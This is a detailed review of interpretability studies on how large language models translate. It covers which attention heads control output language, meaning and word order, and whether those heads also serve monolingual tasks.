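In the clean prompt, only the five example translations show that the model should translate and into which language. Lasnier and colleagues build two counterfactual prompts, each hiding one of these facts. The table shows invented prompts for English to French, with two examples instead of five.

| Prompt | Answer given for "I am hungry" | Answer given for "The shop is closed" | Sentence to translate |
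|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | J'ai faim | Le magasin est fermé | The dog is asleep |
| Mixed languages | Tengo hambre | A loja está fechada | The dog is asleep |
| Random sentences | Il pleut ce matin | Ma sœur habite à Lyon | The dog is asleep |

In the mixed-language prompt, every example is a correct translation, but into various languages other than the source and the target. The examples show that the task is translation, but not that the output should be in French. In the random-sentence prompt, every answer is in French but unrelated to its question, so nothing indicates that the answer should mean the same as the question. A head is a language head if restoring its normal output compensates for the mixed languages, and an equivalence head if restoring it compensates for the random sentences.

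The score for a head *z* is its indirect effect in the restoring direction,

$$\Delta_z = \log p(y \mid \tilde c;\ a_z \leftarrow \bar a_z) - \log p(y \mid \tilde c)$$

where $\tilde c$ is the counterfactual prompt, $\bar a_z$ is the head's average activation over clean prompts, and *y* is the correct next token of the reference translation.

A whole translation has many tokens, and the score depends on which of them the researchers pick. Once the model has "Le" in front of it, for instance, it can see that it is writing French, whatever the examples looked like. To find the position where the two prompts lead to the most different predictions, Lasnier and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the vocabulary,

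$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is large if *P* gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under *Q*. Here *P* is the model's prediction after the clean prompt and *Q* its prediction after the counterfactual prompt. Both runs receive the same opening words of the reference translation through teacher forcing.

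Suppose the translation can start with only three tokens, the French "Le", the Spanish "El" and the Portuguese "O". Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 after the clean prompt, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 after the mixed-language prompt. The KL divergence is 0.80. At the next position, after "Le", the candidates are "chien", "chat" and "cheval". Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 after the clean prompt, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 after the mixed-language prompt, so the divergence is 0.02. The researchers would patch at the first position because the divergence is larger there.

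This choice matters little in larger models but more in smaller ones. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, always using the first token gave the same two strongest language heads. In the 12-billion-parameter model, every strategy that Lasnier and colleagues tried gave similar results when they later used the heads to induce translation.

### Few heads, mostly on one list or the other

In Gemma-3-12B, 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, have markedly larger scores than the rest. These heads are largely the same in all 20 translation directions, and a single example translation in the prompt is enough to find them.

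To compare the two kinds, Lasnier and colleagues took the top 5% of heads under each counterfactual prompt and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 0.13, so two lists of equal length share about 23% of their heads. In the other models it is typically below 0.2. The researchers call the sets mostly disjoint, though whether 0.13 is low depends on the comparison.

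The pattern is less clear when a model is small or handles a language poorly. The smallest Gemma model has more heads with large scores, and restoring some heads makes the correct token less likely. The Qwen models write Swahili poorly, and hardly any head stands out when they translate into it. Language heads also have smaller scores when the target is English, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large share of English in Gemma's training text.

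### Inducing translation without instructions

Patching tests heads one at a time and measures the effect on one token. To test whether the selected heads together are enough to produce whole translations, the researchers gave the model a bare prompt, with a sentence marked as a question and a blank for the answer. They averaged each selected head's output over clean prompts and added these averages, called steering vectors, to the residual stream at every new token.

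Steering about 1% of the heads of each kind was enough for Gemma-3-12B to match or exceed its performance with an explicit instruction to translate. From English into the other languages, it reached an average BLEU of 34.9 and a MetricX score of 4.7. Lasnier and colleagues compare these scores with 37.51 and 4.06 for prompting with five examples. However, the five-example figures average all 20 directions, including the easier ones into English, so the true gap may be smaller.

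Steering only one kind of head worked much less well. With equivalence heads alone, the model often translated English sentences accurately, but into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With language heads alone, it wrote French but sometimes answered only "Vrai" ("True"), which is a sensible reply to a statement labelled as a question. The separation is not complete, though. Of the five such sentences the paper prints, steering the language heads alone still gave a proper French translation of three, and steering the equivalence heads alone gave a French translation of the other two.

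Equivalence vectors also transfer between language pairs. When Lasnier and colleagues combined the language vectors for one direction with the equivalence vectors from another, translation quality stayed about the same, except in directions involving Wolof. Language vectors, by contrast, are specific to their target language. To see what a vector promotes, they converted it into vocabulary scores, as the model does with the output of its last layer. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector from the top language head for French promoted "French", "Quebec" and "à", and the one for Swahili promoted "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The equivalence vectors promoted a jumble of tokens from many scripts.

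A steering vector is a fixed average, the same for every source sentence, so it can make the model preserve a sentence's meaning but cannot contain that meaning. Other parts of the model still have to read the English, find the French words and inflect them. Under the interlingua hypothesis, the model uses those same parts for any text, and the steering results don't contradict this. They support the narrower claim that a few heads are enough to switch translation on and set its language.

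### Removing the heads

In the opposite test, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model an explicit instruction naming both languages and set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. Removing as few as 1% of the heads did substantial damage, and the kind of damage depended on the direction.

Removing language heads made translation from English into other languages collapse, because the model no longer kept to the target language. One output meant to be French contains the phrase "les émissions de dióxido de carbono per unit of GDP", which moves from French through Spanish to English. Such mixtures get very low BLEU scores, since few of the words match the reference. Removing equivalence heads degraded translation more gradually. Without them, when asked to translate into French two sentences on how science uses the scientific method, the model wrote only that science aims to understand the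 world around us. In their summary for the ICML conference, Lasnier and colleagues describe the output without equivalence heads as fluent but inaccurate. They report in the paper that the model also often repeated the source sentence.

Translation into English showed the reverse pattern. It broke down when the researchers removed equivalence heads and declined gradually when they removed language heads. The output stayed in English in both cases. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is the model's default, and that language heads are needed mainly to override it.

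This double dissociation, in which removing each of two parts harms a different ability more, is good evidence that the model uses at least partly different heads to handle the output language and to preserve meaning. The division has exceptions, however. When given the sentences about science to translate, the model without its language heads wrote a short explanation of the scientific method in English instead of mixing languages, so removing those heads had disrupted the task as well as the output language.

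Removing the same share of heads at random, as a control, did much less damage. This control is lenient because Lasnier and colleagues do not require the random heads to come from the same layers as the selected heads. Work on word translation suggests that heads in the early layers have little direct effect on the output, so a random sample from the whole model probably includes many heads that matter little for translation.

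### Path patching on single words

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B on single words, because a word that is one token in both languages has an unambiguous correct answer. They used lists of 115 to 139 words each for Chinese, German, Russian and French, and kept only the words that the model translated correctly.

A typical prompt labels the word "cloud" as English, then gives the Chinese name for Chinese, followed by a colon. The counterfactual prompt replaces that language name with "Nothing", which removes both the target language and the reason to translate. The researchers used path patching in the spoiling direction, with one head at a time as the sender and the model's output as the receiver. They measured the percentage change in the correct word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability,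 and counted a head as crucial if the change exceeded 1%.

Fewer than 5% of the heads met this standard, most of them in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or the same target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads. The two directions of one pair, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, shared more than 70%. Removing the crucial heads for English to Chinese one after another by mean ablation sharply reduced accuracy on the word list, while removing random heads changed it by no more than about 2%.

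Zhang and colleagues distinguish three roles by the heads' attention patterns. Source heads attend to the word that the model must translate, indicator heads to the language names and colons, and positional heads to neighbouring tokens. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes heads specifically responsible for mapping source-language tokens to the target language, although the lists of heads from these studies only partly overlap.

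Positional heads don't seem specialised for translation. Zhang and colleagues write that these heads manage dependencies on context and resolve grammatical agreement, which a model has to do in any text. The last layer's MLP may not be specialised either. Patching it changed the correct word's logit by 70%, far above the 1% threshold for counting a head as crucial, but an MLP so close to the output presumably matters for predicting almost any word, whether or not the model is translating.

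Another of their experiments points towards reuse. When they repeated the search for crucial heads after further training, the pattern had shifted considerably after training on a billion tokens of OSCAR, a collection of non-parallel web text, but had hardly changed after fine-tuning on translated sentence pairs. If these heads served only translation, one would expect translation data to change them more than web text does. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of training also differ in the amount of text and in how far they move the model's weights.

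### Fine-tuning only the selected heads

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the crucial heads on translation. For comparison, they trained the whole model and, separately, an equal number of parameters in randomly chosen components. The table shows BLEU for translation into English and accuracy on English-language tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and commonsense reasoning.

| Trained part of Llama-2-7B | Chinese to English | German to English | Russian to English | MMLU | Commonsense |
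|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 55.3 |
| Everything (6.7 billion parameters) | 20.4 | 35.4 | 25.8 | 42.6 | 50.2 |
| Crucial heads (0.27 billion) | 21.3 | 37.1 | 27.8 | 46.0 | 55.7 |
| Random components (0.27 billion) | 16.9 | 32.5 | 23.7 | 45.9 | 54.9 |

Training about 4% of the parameters improved translation slightly more than training all of them, without lowering the model's scores on the general tests. Training heads chosen for English-to-Chinese translation also helped with languages that were not used to choose them. Training only those heads raised the English-to-Czech BLEU score from 4.4 to 20.8, compared with 20.2 for the fully trained model. In the conference version, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues take the success of selective fine-tuning as evidence that components identified using single words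 also matter for translating sentences.

Training random components preserved the general scores as well as training the crucial heads did, so the preserved scores are not evidence that those heads are specialised for translation. The scores held up because most of the weights stayed the same in both cases. Training random components also produced 7.7 of the 12.3 BLEU points gained in translation from German and 1.3 of the 5.7 gained from Chinese. Training the crucial heads clearly improves translation more, but the experiment cannot show whether MMLU performance depends on them, because training may have left intact whatever they contribute to it.

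The advantage of the crucial heads is also uncertain for English-to-Chinese translation, where the preprint gives their BLEU score as 30.7 in one table and 27.6 in another. Both tables give 30.3 for full training and 26.4 for random components. If 27.6 is correct, the crucial heads outperformed random components by only 1.2 BLEU points.

### Function vectors for translation

Todd, Li and colleagues call the vector that they compute for each task a *function vector*. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, apply their method to word translation. They start with a prompt of correct word pairs, such as English words with their French translations. The counterfactual prompt contains the same words, but the French ones are shuffled so that the pairs no longer match. They restore one head at a time to its average output on correct prompts and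 measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads,

$$v = \sum_{z \in A} \bar a_z$$

where *A* is the set of selected heads. The researchers then add this vector to the residual stream at one layer, on a prompt that contains no examples. Residual vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so Laiyk and colleagues scale the function vector to match,

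$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha \lVert h_l \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h_l$ is the token's vector at layer *l*, and *α* sets the strength of the intervention.

They extracted vectors for translating English to French, German and Spanish in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya), then tested each vector on 120 English words and ten target languages. A vector from one translation direction raised the correct translation's rank among the model's predicted next tokens in all ten languages, most strongly in the middle layers. For "password" in Llama, the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" rose by 21 percentage points, and the probabilities of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations rose slightly. The vector seems to carry a general signal to translate that mostly doesn't specify the target language. Steering only the equivalence heads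 in Gemma-3-12B has a similar effect.

Many of the heads behind the vectors are also the same across translation directions. Of the ten highest-ranked heads, eight were shared by all directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. All of these directions are from English into Western European languages, so the overlap could be lower between less similar directions.

To test whether the model needs this signal, Laiyk and colleagues removed it. With *u* as the function vector scaled to length one, they replaced each residual vector *h* at a chosen layer with

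$$\tilde h = h - \alpha (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The product $h \cdot u$ measures how far *h* points in the direction of *u*. When *α* is 1, the subtraction removes all of *h* in that direction and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. The correct translation then fell in the ranking, again in other target languages as well as the one the vector came from.

Laiyk and colleagues went further than the other studies by also testing the altered models on eleven general benchmarks. Eight were in English, and three were German, Spanish and French versions of MMLU. Of the 33 results, 21 did not change, 7 improved and 5 got worse. The researchers describe the changes as at most one or two points, although accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell by three points in Gemma, from 73% to 70%. Outside English, the largest drop was two points, for Spanish in Gemma.

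This is the best evidence for specialisation in any of these papers, since an intervention harmed translation but left a range of other tasks almost intact. One weakness is that Laiyk and colleagues measured translation by rank and the other tasks by accuracy. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, a small disturbance can push a word down hundreds of places, while a multiple-choice answer changes only if another option overtakes it. They also report no results for removing a random direction, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to translation comes from removing this particular one.

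More importantly, the intervention removed a direction but left the heads working. In another task, the same heads may write something quite different into the residual stream, and projecting out the translation signal would not affect that output. The result supports the claim that the *signal* is specific to translation, but it does not rule out that the heads producing it also serve monolingual tasks.

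### Whether monolingual tasks need these heads

A head is specific to translation if intervening on it harms translation but leaves monolingual tasks intact. The table shows how far each experiment tests the second condition.

| Study | Intervention | Monolingual test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Selected heads set to zero | None | |
| Zhang and colleagues | Selected heads removed by mean ablation | None | |
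| Zhang and colleagues | Selected heads trained on translation | MMLU and commonsense questions | No loss, and almost none with random components |
| Laiyk and colleagues | Function vector removed at one layer | Eleven benchmarks, three not in English | Losses of at most three points, with no random direction for comparison |

Neither study that removed heads tested the model on a monolingual task. Their random controls show that the chosen heads matter more for translation than other heads do, but not that they matter only for translation. Suppose that removing the chosen 1% of heads lowers BLEU from 35 to 5 and accuracy on French minimal pairs from 95% to 70%, while removing random heads lowers BLEU only to 33. The chosen heads would then serve more than translation, but an experiment that measures only BLEU would not detect the drop in accuracy.

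Finding the same heads in many translation directions can't fill this gap, just as it couldn't settle the case for reuse. Translating always involves writing text, so a head that the model needs for writing any text would also appear in every direction.

Language heads are more likely than the other kind to have a monolingual use. If English is Gemma's default, the model may have to override that default whenever it writes French, including when it continues a French text or answers a French question. The vectors that favour "French" and "à" would be useful there too. But a French text already contains plenty of French to follow, so the model may need these heads less than it does when a prompt ends in an English sentence. Removing the language heads while the model continues French text would show whether it needs them there, but Lasnier and colleagues do not report such a test.

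There is one indirect comparison of how equivalence heads behave on translation prompts and on ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues averaged the output of the top equivalence head over translation prompts for each direction, and over 1,000 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averages from different translation directions generally had similarities of 0.7 to 0.9 with each other, but close to 0 with the average from web text. The head therefore does something on translation prompts that it does not do, on average, on web pages. It could still be useful on those pages, because outputs that vary with the content of each passage largely cancel out in an average. It might also produce the same output for other tasks in which an answer must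 match a question, such as paraphrasing a sentence in the same language.

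## The case that sharing differs between the steps of translation

To translate "I saw the green car" into French, a model has to write in French, put the noun before the adjective, and carry over the meaning of "green car". A model that continues a French story also has to write in French and order the words correctly, but it has no source sentence to translate. The component that orders words might therefore serve both tasks, while the one that carries over meaning serves only translation. On this view, researchers can't classify all of translation as either shared or specific, because each step may use different components.

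To support this view, researchers have to intervene on one step without changing the others, then test each step's components on a monolingual task. Several studies have separated the steps for words and short phrases, but hardly any have added the monolingual test.

### Changing the word but not the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, studied how Llama 2 7B translates single words. Each prompt gives five translated word pairs and then a word to translate. In one example, the first prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". While the model processed the lemon prompt, they replaced the last token's vector at the output of one layer with the corresponding vector from the book prompt, so all later layers computed on the replacement.

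This patch swaps the whole residual stream at one position, so it can't identify individual heads. It does show at what depth in the network the output language and the word each appear in the vector.

| Layer of the patch | What the model then writes |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without a patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the vector from the book prompt already makes the model write Italian but doesn't yet contain "book". The remaining layers therefore take the meaning from the French word for "lemon" and express it in Italian. Dumas and colleagues averaged over 200 pairs of prompts and accepted every valid translation, so "magasin" and "boutique" both count as French for "shop".

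One combination, "book" in Chinese, did not appear. To produce it, they patched at the last token of the source word instead of the last token of the prompt, at the chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, so the patch had changed the word without changing the output language.

Both results are compatible with two accounts of how the model stores meaning. On one account, the vector for a word is a sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, $z = z_C + z_\ell$. On the other, the concept exists only in a form tied to its language, and the model needs a separate route for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues distinguished the two by averaging. They took the vectors for the same concept from prompts with *k* different input languages and patched in the mean. If the first account is right, the mean is

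$$\bar z = z_C + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the first account is right, the mean keeps the concept and mixes only the language parts. If the second is right, the mean is a mixture of several language-specific concepts, and translation should suffer. Dumas and colleagues averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, and the correct Chinese word became more probable than when they patched from a single prompt. Averaging also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya-23-8B. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the languages share the concept and their individual errors cancel.

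This is good evidence for the reading half of the interlingua hypothesis. It doesn't quite rule out entanglement, since averaging could also help if the five vectors were language-specific and merely similar. The experiment also covers only isolated words, which don't need to be inflected or put in order.

### Word order as a separate step

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests word order as well as language and content. The experiment again patches the last token's vector from a donor prompt into an original prompt. In the paper's example, the original prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and already supplies "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture". The donor prompt asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and supplies "Ik zag de", so the next word should be "rode". The prompts differ in language, word order and content, which gives eight possible next words.

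| Next word | Language | Word order | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| voiture (car) | French | Noun first | Green car |
| verte (green) | French | Adjective first | Green car |
| chaise (chair) | French | Noun first | Red chair |
| rouge (red) | French | Adjective first | Red chair |
| auto (car) | Dutch | Noun first | Green car |
| groene (green) | Dutch | Adjective first | Green car |
| stoel (chair) | Dutch | Noun first | Red chair |
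| rode (red) | Dutch | Adjective first | Red chair |

The key word in the test is "verte". It is a French word in a position where French requires a noun, so it would be the wrong next word in either translation. If the model represented word order and language together, a patch deep enough to affect the order would change the output directly from "voiture" to the Dutch "groene". "Verte" should become likely only if the model can use Dutch word order while still writing French.

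That is what happened in Llama 3 8B with this pair of languages. The most likely word became "verte" when the patch was at layer 14, "groene" at layer 17 and "rode" at layer 19. The study repeats the test with two other constructions, the order of verb and object and the order of modal and main verb. It also repeats the test on two other models, the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mix of languages. The next table shows the largest rise in probability that a patch caused, averaged over all language pairs, with the layer of the patch in brackets.

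| Construction | Model | Donor's word order only | Donor's word order and language | Donor's word order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | Llama 3 8B | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| | mGPT | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| Verb and object | Llama 3 8B | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
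| | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| Modal and main verb | Llama 3 8B | 0.05 (15) | 0.19 (16) | 0.57 (31) |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 0.06 (18) | 0.37 (19) | 0.63 (29) |
| | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.07 (12) | 0.35 (23) |

In eight of the nine rows, the layers increase from left to right, so word order comes before language and language before content. The exception is Llama 3 with verbs and objects, where order and language both peak at layer 14. But two of the eight rows are for mGPT and have a word-order effect of 0.00, so their peak layers for word order mean little. In the other seven rows, the word-order effect is at most 0.10. On average, then, a patch can make the misplaced word somewhat more likely, but it rarely makes the model write it.

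Aya also fits the pattern less well than its averages suggest. With French and Dutch, its word order and language both switch at the same layer. When the researchers tested Llama 3 on 27 natural sentences from FLORES instead of constructed phrases, its order and language effects again peaked together, at 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. They consider that sample too small for a conclusion.

The content effect can peak at layer 25 even if the model works out the content in earlier layers. After a patch at layer 14, later heads can still attend to "green car" in the original prompt and overwrite the content from the donor's vector. The donor's content survives only when the patch comes after most of this copying. The late peak is therefore consistent with Brinton and colleagues, who found the strongest heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B in layers 13 and 14, because heads there can bring content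 forward and later heads can do so again.

*Separating Syntax from Language* also converts the vectors of intermediate layers into vocabulary scores, as if each layer were the last, without any patching. In the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya, the highest-scoring words are English, even when the model translates between two other languages. When the model translates the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, "apple" scores higher than "red" in these layers, whereas "red" scores higher when it translates from French into German. The model therefore already follows the target language's word order while the words are still English. In mGPT, no English words appear in the intermediate layers.

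### A head for word order

The word-order study then looked for individual heads, by patching one at a time in the layer where the order switches. In Llama 3, head 25 in layer 14 (head 14.25) stands out, and in Aya it is head 15.0. The measure is a ratio,

$$R(z, t) = \frac{P(t \mid z \text{ patched})}{\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{z' \in H} P(t \mid z' \text{ patched})}$$

where *t* is a candidate word and *H* contains all heads in the layer. Patching the leading head in Llama 3 or Aya makes words in the donor's order up to three to five times as likely as patching an average head does. In mGPT, the highest ratio is about 1.44, and the same head also affects the output language. Since *R* is a ratio, it can be high even if the word remains unlikely.

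To check that these heads respond to word order and not to the language itself, the researchers replaced a head's activation with its average over translations into another language. French and Vietnamese both put the noun first, while German puts the adjective first. If the head deals only with word order, the Vietnamese average should change little in a translation into French, and the German average should shift the prediction from noun to adjective without making German words more likely. The results follow this pattern clearly in mGPT and Llama 3 and more weakly in Aya, but the researchers call the effect small. Llama 3 and Aya showed no effect when translating into German. The researchers suggest that this may reflect an interaction between how closely the languages are related and how much training text each has, but they did not test this.

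The head's average outputs for French, Italian and Vietnamese don't resemble each other, though they should if the head wrote a common "noun first" signal. The paper concludes that the head has the same function across languages but doesn't represent word order in the same way. Alternatively, the order signal may be such a small part of the head's output that comparing whole vectors misses it.

A word-order head is an obvious candidate for a shared component, because every French text needs French word order. An easy test would be to remove head 14.25 while Llama 3 continues "J'ai vu la" with no English sentence before it, and see whether adjectives start to appear where nouns belong. The study used only translation prompts, so nobody yet knows whether the head orders words in general or only rearranges them when the source sentence has a different order.

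### Copying tokens and copying words

Work on how models copy text comes closest to directly comparing translation with monolingual tasks. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, which lets a model repeat an unfamiliar string. This is of little use for translation, because a phrase and its translation can have different tokens and lengths, as with the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose that models have *concept induction heads*, which copy a whole word at once, as well as the heads described above, which they call *token induction heads*.

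To find concept heads, they use words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing".

1. The clean prompt is a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w".
2. In the counterfactual prompt, different random tokens replace the entire first half, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
3. The researchers run the counterfactual prompt and restore one head's clean activation at the last random token before the final "w".
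4. They measure how much more likely "ax" becomes one position later.

At the patched position, the next token is "w". A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w" and do nothing for "ax". If restoring a head makes "ax" more likely, the head presumably carried information about the rest of the word. With $c_2$ as the second token of a word *c* and *C* as the set of 1,024 test items, which were names and other multi-token entities, the score is

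$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \left[ P(c_2 \mid x_{\text{cf}};\ z \leftarrow z_{\text{clean}}) - P(c_2 \mid x_{\text{cf}}) \right]$$

This is an indirect effect in the restoring direction, measured in probability. For token heads, the researchers replace the word with random tokens and measure the effect on the next token.

The scores are tiny. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B, head 14.1, raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, which is still about ten times the runner-up's score. The attention patterns give some independent support. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token heads attend to the word's first token and concept heads to its last, where earlier work found that models collect the meaning of a word. In Llama 2, a head's concept score correlates at 0.44 with its attention to the end of the word. Few heads have both a high concept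 score and a high token score, and across all heads the two scores are uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads on each list by mean ablation. Each test prompt contains a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that gives the translation, synonym or copy of each word. The model has to fill in the last entry of the second list. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and scored the first token of the answer. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

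| Second list | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| English translations | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| The same English words | Little change | Little change |
| The same words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| The same nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |

The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest when the researchers had removed about 80 concept heads, or 8% of the model's 1,024 heads. The gap reversed when they removed token heads instead, so the two tasks show a double dissociation. Each set of heads also serves as a control for the other, and this control is stricter in one respect than removing random heads, because each set matters for one of the tasks.

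The rows for synonyms and antonyms show that these tasks fail together with translation, even though they are entirely in English. By this measure, the heads that carry meaning in translation are shared with monolingual tasks that need a word's meaning, but not with those that need only its form.

The same distinction may explain why the strongest head that Brinton and colleagues found had little effect on same-language copying, because a concept head would also have little effect on it.

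Either route is normally enough to copy English words, so neither ablation hurts that task. To isolate the concept route, Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked Llama 2 to copy an English sentence. The model paraphrased it, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moving other phrases around while mostly keeping the meaning. Llama 3 8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing. Concept heads can therefore reproduce text within a single language, although ablating those heads alone would not reveal this.

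The pattern is clearer in some models than in others. Llama 3 and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results to Llama 2, but removing concept heads from OLMo-2 also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The separation in Llama 2 is weaker for single-token words, where copying the next token and copying the whole word are nearly the same. The monolingual tasks are also narrow, since they all use lists of words and none tests grammar or running text. The model was also poor at synonyms before any heads were removed.

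### Separate heads for the word and for the language

Dumas and colleagues changed the word and the language separately by patching whole vectors. Feucht and colleagues changed the word by patching the outputs of attention heads. They took the outputs of the top concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, the same number that best separated translation from nonsense copying.

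They then patched the heads that produce function vectors, which encode the task. Patching these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the meaning of the word being translated. In this respect, these heads behave like the language heads of Lasnier and colleagues. The result depends on the languages, though, since the same patch from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not produce Italian.

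Removing either group harms translation, because translation requires information about both the word and the task. An ablation that measures only translation accuracy would therefore not distinguish the two groups, although patching shows that they contribute differently. However, the groups overlap in both Llama models, where the head with the highest concept score also has the highest function-vector score, by a large margin.

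### Grammar that several languages share

Once a model has the meaning and the output language, it still has to choose the right grammatical forms. There is a good deal of evidence on how models do this in different languages, but it concerns sharing *between languages*, not between translation and monolingual tasks. A model might use the same head for verb endings in Spanish and Italian and still not use that head when it translates. The studies below contain no translation prompts, so they bear on translation only if a model uses the same grammar components when it translates into a language as when it writes in that language from scratch.

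*The Same But Different* compares English and Chinese on sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers counted how often each head in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M made a sizeable contribution to the residual stream over 50 examples. The English and Chinese counts have a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task in English and an unrelated English task. Path patching showed that many of the important heads play the same roles in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other one.

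The comparison value of 0.48 shows how much two tasks can overlap without having any obvious operation in common, presumably because some heads are active in almost everything a model does. A similar overlap between translation and a grammar test would therefore be weak evidence that they share a more specific operation.

The researchers also examined two models that share no training data, GPT-2 small for English and a Chinese model of the same size and design. Both solve the task with nearly the same sequence of steps, with some differences, such as heads in GPT-2 that suppress the correct name and a head in the Chinese model that suppresses the repeated one. Because two separate models can't share a component, this similarity doesn't prove that a multilingual model uses the same components for both languages, which has to be tested inside a single model.

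The components differ where the languages' grammar differs. English marks the past tense on the verb and Chinese does not. Qwen2-0.5B was tested on prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", for which the English answer is "walked" and the Chinese answer is the same verb unchanged. Removing three heads that copy the verb lowered the correct answer's rank by about 142 places on average in English and 202 in Chinese. Removing the MLPs of the last few layers reduced the share of prompts for which the model ranked the correct word first from 58% to 18% in English, but only from about 25% to 24% in Chinese. The model thus uses the same heads to find the verb in both languages, and in English it also uses the late MLPs to put the verb into the past tense.

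Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six models. Each prompt introduces the conjugation of a verb, then gives a pronoun and the verb form without its ending. The clean and counterfactual prompts differ in the pronoun, for instance "yo" (I) and "tú" (you) in Spanish. They restored one head at a time and measured what share of the gap between the two endings it closed. This gave them a map of important heads for each language, and they correlated the maps for every pair of languages within a model.

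Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the mean correlation is 0.59. This mean ranges from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the forms compared, and individual language pairs vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not mark these differences on the verb, so restoring a head cannot close a gap between endings. For comparisons that include these languages, Gidi and colleagues instead measured how much restoring a head raises the score of the correct form. By this measure, the maps of these four languages are much less like those of the others. English falls in between. In all six models, its map is more like those of the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where the English verb takes an "-s", than in other forms.

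The English result is the most persuasive because only the need for an ending changes, while the language and type of prompt stay the same. It suggests that models reuse heads when two languages require the same operation. Gidi and colleagues also report that shared heads distribute their attention similarly across languages, with a similarity of about 0.93. But they sort attention into only three categories, and more than two thirds of it falls into the catch-all category, so high similarity is to be expected. The prompts also resemble a grammar drill more than ordinary text, and the study leaves out the MLPs, which contributed heavily to forming the past tense in Qwen.

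A different method leads to a similar conclusion. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, searched for a direction in the residual stream that controls a grammatical choice. For a pair of sentences that begin "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", they trained a direction *a*, scaled to length one, so that the replacement

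$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\, a$$

changes the prediction from "is" to "are". Here *b* is the vector from the singular sentence and *s* the one from the plural sentence. Only the part of *b* along *a* changes. They then applied the direction they had found in one language to sentences in another.

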